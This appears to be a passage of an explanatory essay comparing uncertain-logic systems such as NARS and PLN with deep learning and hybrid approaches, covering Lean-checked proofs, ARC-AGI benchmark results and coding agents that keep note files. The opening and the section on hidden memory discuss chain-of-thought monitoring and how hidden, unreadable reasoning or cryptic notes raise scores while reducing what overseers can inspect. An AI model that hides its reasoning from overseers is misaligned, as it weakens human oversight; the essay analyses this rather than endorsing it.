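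The best argument for deep learning is that people can measure and improve it. Researchers can compare thousands of stated probabilities with outcomes and retrain the model where the two differ. No comparable calibration results seem to exist for NARS or PLN. Monitoring a model's reasoning also doesn't require that reasoning to be perfectly faithful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that an unfaithful chain of thought can still reveal misbehavior.

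Supporters of logic can answer that such measurements go out of date. OpenAI's reassuring result in March 2026 was followed by a warning in November, whereas NAL's deduction rule stays the same when a company replaces its language model. They can also point out that an ordinary program, rather than deep learning, produces the most dependable records in this comparison. It writes the receipts, stores them explicitly and keeps the signing key away from the model.

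## How do hybrid systems compare with deep learning in what they can do?

Under a broad definition, neurosymbolic systems include a language model paired with a separate program that runs its tool calls and signs the receipts, a model that writes proofs for a proof checker, and NARS with a neural translator. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as neurosymbolic. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of 34 specialists. It lists, among other contested questions, whether the learning part has to be a neural network and whether language models count by themselves.

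The definition matters because the most impressive results for "neurosymbolic AI" come from systems with no uncertain logic. These systems also produce different records.

| Kind of system | Example | What a person can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that reasons in an uncertain logic | NARS; PLN in Hyperon | Statements with a frequency or strength, a confidence and, in NARS, a list of inputs |
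| Neural network with an exact checker | A language model that writes proofs for Lean | A complete proof, without degrees of support |
| Language model that writes and runs code | Coding agents that solve puzzles | Code, notes and logs, sometimes alongside hidden reasoning |

### Uncertain logics

Agents that reason in an uncertain logic have achieved little on tasks that other systems also attempt. Goertzel's systems began with Webmind, a late-1990s project to run many pattern-recognizing programs across the internet. Its successor, Novamente, was built around the AtomSpace, and much of its code became OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel recalls in *OpenCog Hyperon* that Novamente produced research papers and "some limited practical deployments", mainly in language processing and signal analysis.

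The recent evidence for NARS is small in scale. Xu's agent learned when to press a button in four simple simulations. Gabriel and Wang's benchmark has 1,000 problems, but it can't measure how well NARS reasons because they kept only the problems that NARS got right. OmegaClaw can draw on everything its language model can do, but nobody has measured what the logic adds. No benchmark appears to have published scores for both a leading language model and any of NARS, PLN or Hyperon.

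The puzzle benchmarks that AI companies often report would be a poor test of a logic designed to handle uncertainty, because their rules never vary. Once an agent has found a rule, a confidence value adds little. A logic such as NAL should have its best chance where evidence is noisy and some sources turn out to be false. A fair comparison might give a NARS agent and a language model the same few hundred drug reports, withdraw some of them halfway through, and score both systems on their predictions for the next patients.

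### Proofs and verified software

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, with a small core program that checks every step. A language model can propose a proof, read the error message if Lean rejects it, and try again. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 are right is less than one in 10³⁰. If Lean checks each step as the model writes it, the model can retry only the steps it gets wrong, and it finishes after about 200 attempts at single steps on average. Real proofs are harder, because a valid step may not help prove the theorem.

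d'Avila Garcez considers the accumulation of errors over many steps a basic weakness of reasoning in language models. An exact checker removes that weakness wherever it applies. It can also help to train the model. Marra and colleagues note that theorem provers and solvers already supply training signals for frontier models, so they regard symbolic methods as central to how developers build those models.

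This combination produced notable results in mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

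One model can also check another's work. OpenAI used an internal model to produce a proof it announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that OpenAI had released, then formalized and verified the proof, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

In software, Claude has written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). In some cases it first had to patch bugs it found. Earlier projects of this kind took years of expert work, and verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. The new proofs cover narrower properties. One shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to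 a set size.

All this is strong evidence for pairing neural networks with symbolic tools, but it has very little bearing on uncertain logics. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without computing a frequency or a confidence. A Lean proof does have excellent provenance, since anyone can trace the axioms and earlier theorems it depends on. But researchers designed NAL and PLN for questions that no exact checker can settle, such as whether a drug is safe for Maria.

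Exact checking also leaves people to judge whether the formal statement matches what they intended. Suppose a hospital wants proof that its software never gives a patient more than the maximum daily dose. If a model translates this as "no single dose exceeds the daily maximum", Lean can certify a program that gives a patient three maximum doses in a day.

### Puzzles without a neural network

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out rules it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task was solved by at least two members of the public. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games without instructions.

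François Chollet, who devised the series, long expected that deep learning alone would not solve these puzzles. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) summarized their view as "Deep learning is not enough to beat ARC Prize." They proposed adding program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits some examples.

AlexNot is an experiment in how far such a search can go without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes how it looks for the program that best compresses the example grids, which favors programs that are short and make few errors. It varies and selects candidate programs over many rounds, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts such as movement and counting. It outputs a range of possible answers with an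 approximate probability for each, and a person can read all of its reasoning.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public set at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

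The newest results make that conclusion look less important. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, released the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, without a neural network | Public set | 13.33% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% |
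| A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch | Public leaderboard | 35.69% |
| Frieder's coding agents | Public leaderboard | 87.22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private set | 90.4% |
| Fields Model, the 2026 winner | Private set | 91.25% |

These scores come from different sets of tasks, so small gaps between them mean little. The organizers hide the semi-private and private tasks to keep developers from tuning their systems to them, but AlexNot's developers could study the public ones. NVARC's winning score of 24.03% came from the private tasks, so the difference between it and 31.53% doesn't show how much AlexNot added. But the gap between 31.53% and about 90% is too large to be explained by differences between the task sets.

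AlexNot's main achievement is its efficiency. Case and Danger estimate that it costs less than 1/5,000 as much per task as leading systems from 2025. They present it as a proof of concept and reject a return to purely symbolic AI.

### Coding agents that keep their own belief stores

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong system of the third kind. Several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs that transform the grids. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system ran offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors.

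In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Frieder's agents try short series of actions to test their guesses about the rules. They save confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The agents aren't trained during the games, so anything they learn about a game has to be in their files or their current context. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

These files are close to a belief store, though their rules have labels such as "confirmed" instead of a frequency and a confidence. A person can open the files, find a confirmed rule and delete it. This design helps the agents win, so nobody had to impose it for safety.

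Keeping a record of raw evidence also seems to help. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) studied an agent that writes scripts and notes while the surrounding software logs every action and observation. The agent kept adding notes without removing old claims, and it resolved the resulting contradictions by checking the log. It also abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a boundary in the sequence of tasks, but this did little harm because it could rebuild their contents from the log. Faisal reports that the winner of the contest's paper prize likewise gave a model its complete history and let it search that history with code.

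NARS, by contrast, keeps derived beliefs with short lists of the inputs they came from, and may discard the original evidence over time. Its designers had good reasons to save memory in the 1990s, but storage is now cheap. A NARS agent with a full log could recover the inputs missing from its lists.

### Hidden memory and readable notes

The best ARC-AGI-3 scores are less encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect an agent's reasoning. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, which people can read. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form testers cannot see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. Faisal reports similar gaps for newer models.

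| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The adapter also summarizes long conversations, so hidden reasoning may not account for the whole gap. OpenAI had already found a large effect with an earlier model, which its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes to retained reasoning and summarization together. The adapter also made Astra's best run cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it. A company that cares mainly about performance therefore has good reason to choose the memory that outsiders can't read.

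Relying on visible notes may hurt performance less than it used to. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was the best model on ARC-AGI-3 in July, with 30.2%. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard harness.

But visible notes can be hard to read. Astra invented a compact notation for its games. A note such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" is clear enough, since it gives the player's position, load and direction. Another note, "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", means nothing to someone who hasn't studied the game. If a pharmacy agent wrote about Maria this way, the pharmacist would need a key to the notation and have to trust that the agent used it consistently.

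These figures are not a fair basis for ranking AlexNot against Astra, because AlexNot solved static grids from a public set, while Astra played interactive games it had not seen. ARC Prize also notes that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most real situations, and does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that 70 years of AI research favor general methods that use growing computing power. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but simpler methods with more computation eventually overtook those systems. Sutton recommended search and learning, two methods that keep improving with more computation.

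The lesson of Sutton's essay applies most clearly to projects such as Cyc, whose staff wrote down common sense by hand. People often cite the essay against symbolic AI in general, but its argument doesn't go that far. Search is a classic symbolic method, and a proof checker makes search more useful. NAL contains no medical facts, only general rules for weighing evidence, so its supporters can say that it is the kind of general method Sutton wanted. But he also required that a method keep improving with more computing power, and they have not yet shown that NAL does.

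Goertzel agrees with part of the lesson. He recalls in *OpenCog Hyperon* that as a young man he thought it "absurd" to hand-code all the knowledge needed for human-like thought, and that he later wondered whether his early systems had failed for lack of scale. But he disagrees with advocates of scaling about how the system should be designed. He thinks human-level intelligence needs many interacting methods, and that current language models "or anything centered on these" will not reach it. His group's own agent, OmegaClaw, does have a language model at its center, so he now relies on one for practical work.

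d'Avila Garcez objects that ever larger networks need enormous amounts of data and energy. He would scale up a cycle instead: train a network a little, extract rules from it, reason with the rules, put the results back into the network, and repeat. For instance, a network might learn from pictures that if one tower is taller than a second and the second is taller than a third, the first is taller than the third. Once someone has extracted this as a rule, it holds for towers of any height and also for numbers. Marra and colleagues cite some experimental support for the general idea. In one study, joint training of a network and symbolic rules helped a system go from short sums to longer ones.

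D'Avila Garcez calls knowledge extraction the main bottleneck and says it may be impossible for a large language model because of the model's size. His proposal is therefore more convincing for small networks than as an alternative to the best-performing models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, argued in a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that leading models improved partly because they could call on symbolic tools such as a code interpreter. Under d'Avila Garcez's definition, an agent that runs the code it writes counts as neurosymbolic. The top coding agents on ARC-AGI also search for programs and test them against the examples, much as Knoop and Chollet recommended in 2024.

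Defenders of scaling can answer that a neural network does the searching. Nobody gave the network a library of hand-written concepts like the one AlexNot's developers supplied, and the interpreter it uses is an ordinary programming tool. Astra's results strengthen this reply. ARC Prize describes running code as a feature of a separate test, in which Astra wrote its own maze solver and a program to check its predictions against the game, so the model apparently reached 99.9% without running any code. It used symbols in its notes, but no separate symbolic program did its reasoning.

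The hybrid view that AI needs explicit symbols and exact tools for some work has held up well. However, these results don't support the version that matters for NARS and PLN, which is that designers must build in a particular logic.

Sutton's own position should concern advocates of both hybrid systems and deep learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that language models depend heavily on human knowledge in the form of text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. NARS researchers also want systems that learn from experience, but coding agents already do a version of this when they learn the rules of a game by playing it.

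### Obstacles to scaling

Search is the oldest obstacle. If a program has ten steps and each step can be one of 50 operations, there are almost 10¹⁷ possible programs, far too many to test. If a neural network can narrow each step to three likely operations, only 59,049 remain. This is why combining networks with search works so well, and why the result tends to depend mostly on the quality of the network.

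Probabilistic reasoning has a similar difficulty. A common remedy is to compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. A computer can then answer many questions in time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the circuit can become exponentially large. Marra and colleagues nevertheless argue that symbolic methods can scale. Modern logic solvers handle some problems with millions of variables, and an approximate training method has worked for proteins with thousands of interacting amino acids.

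One remedy they describe, "anytime" algorithms, would suit a safety gate. These algorithms compute a lower and an upper limit on a probability and tighten both as they run. If a hospital blocks any release with more than a 1% risk of harm, the program might first report a range of 0% to 30%, and later 0.4% to 0.9%. It could stop there, because the upper limit is below 1%. The limits are only as good as the rules and probabilities used to compute them, and a hard problem could keep the agent waiting too long.

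Having to write knowledge by hand is less of an obstacle now that language models can turn a drug leaflet into formal statements in seconds. But some of those statements may be false, and a model can produce them far faster than a pharmacist can check them, so checking becomes the slow step.

Graphics processors suit neural networks better than they suit systems such as Hyperon. They are fast when they apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers, which is most of what a neural network needs. A system such as Hyperon follows links between many small records scattered through memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Researchers have rearranged some logical circuits into layers that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and Goertzel's group has been working with partners on a chip that puts processors inside the memory. Marra and colleagues caution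 that faster hardware does not stop the number of combinations from growing.

Limited funding also makes the thin record of uncertain logics harder to interpret, because nobody knows what NARS or PLN would do with a fraction of the investment that language models have received. Goertzel jokes about how little funding Hyperon has. Marra and colleagues think academic researchers would struggle to compete with industry on applications, because private companies have so much more data and computing power.

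It cannot be the whole explanation, though. Frieder's agents reached the top ranks on limited hardware because they started from an open language model that someone else had paid to train. NARS developers have no comparable starting point. Statements in large public stores of facts such as Wikidata generally lack the counts of positive and negative evidence that NAL needs to compute a frequency and a confidence.
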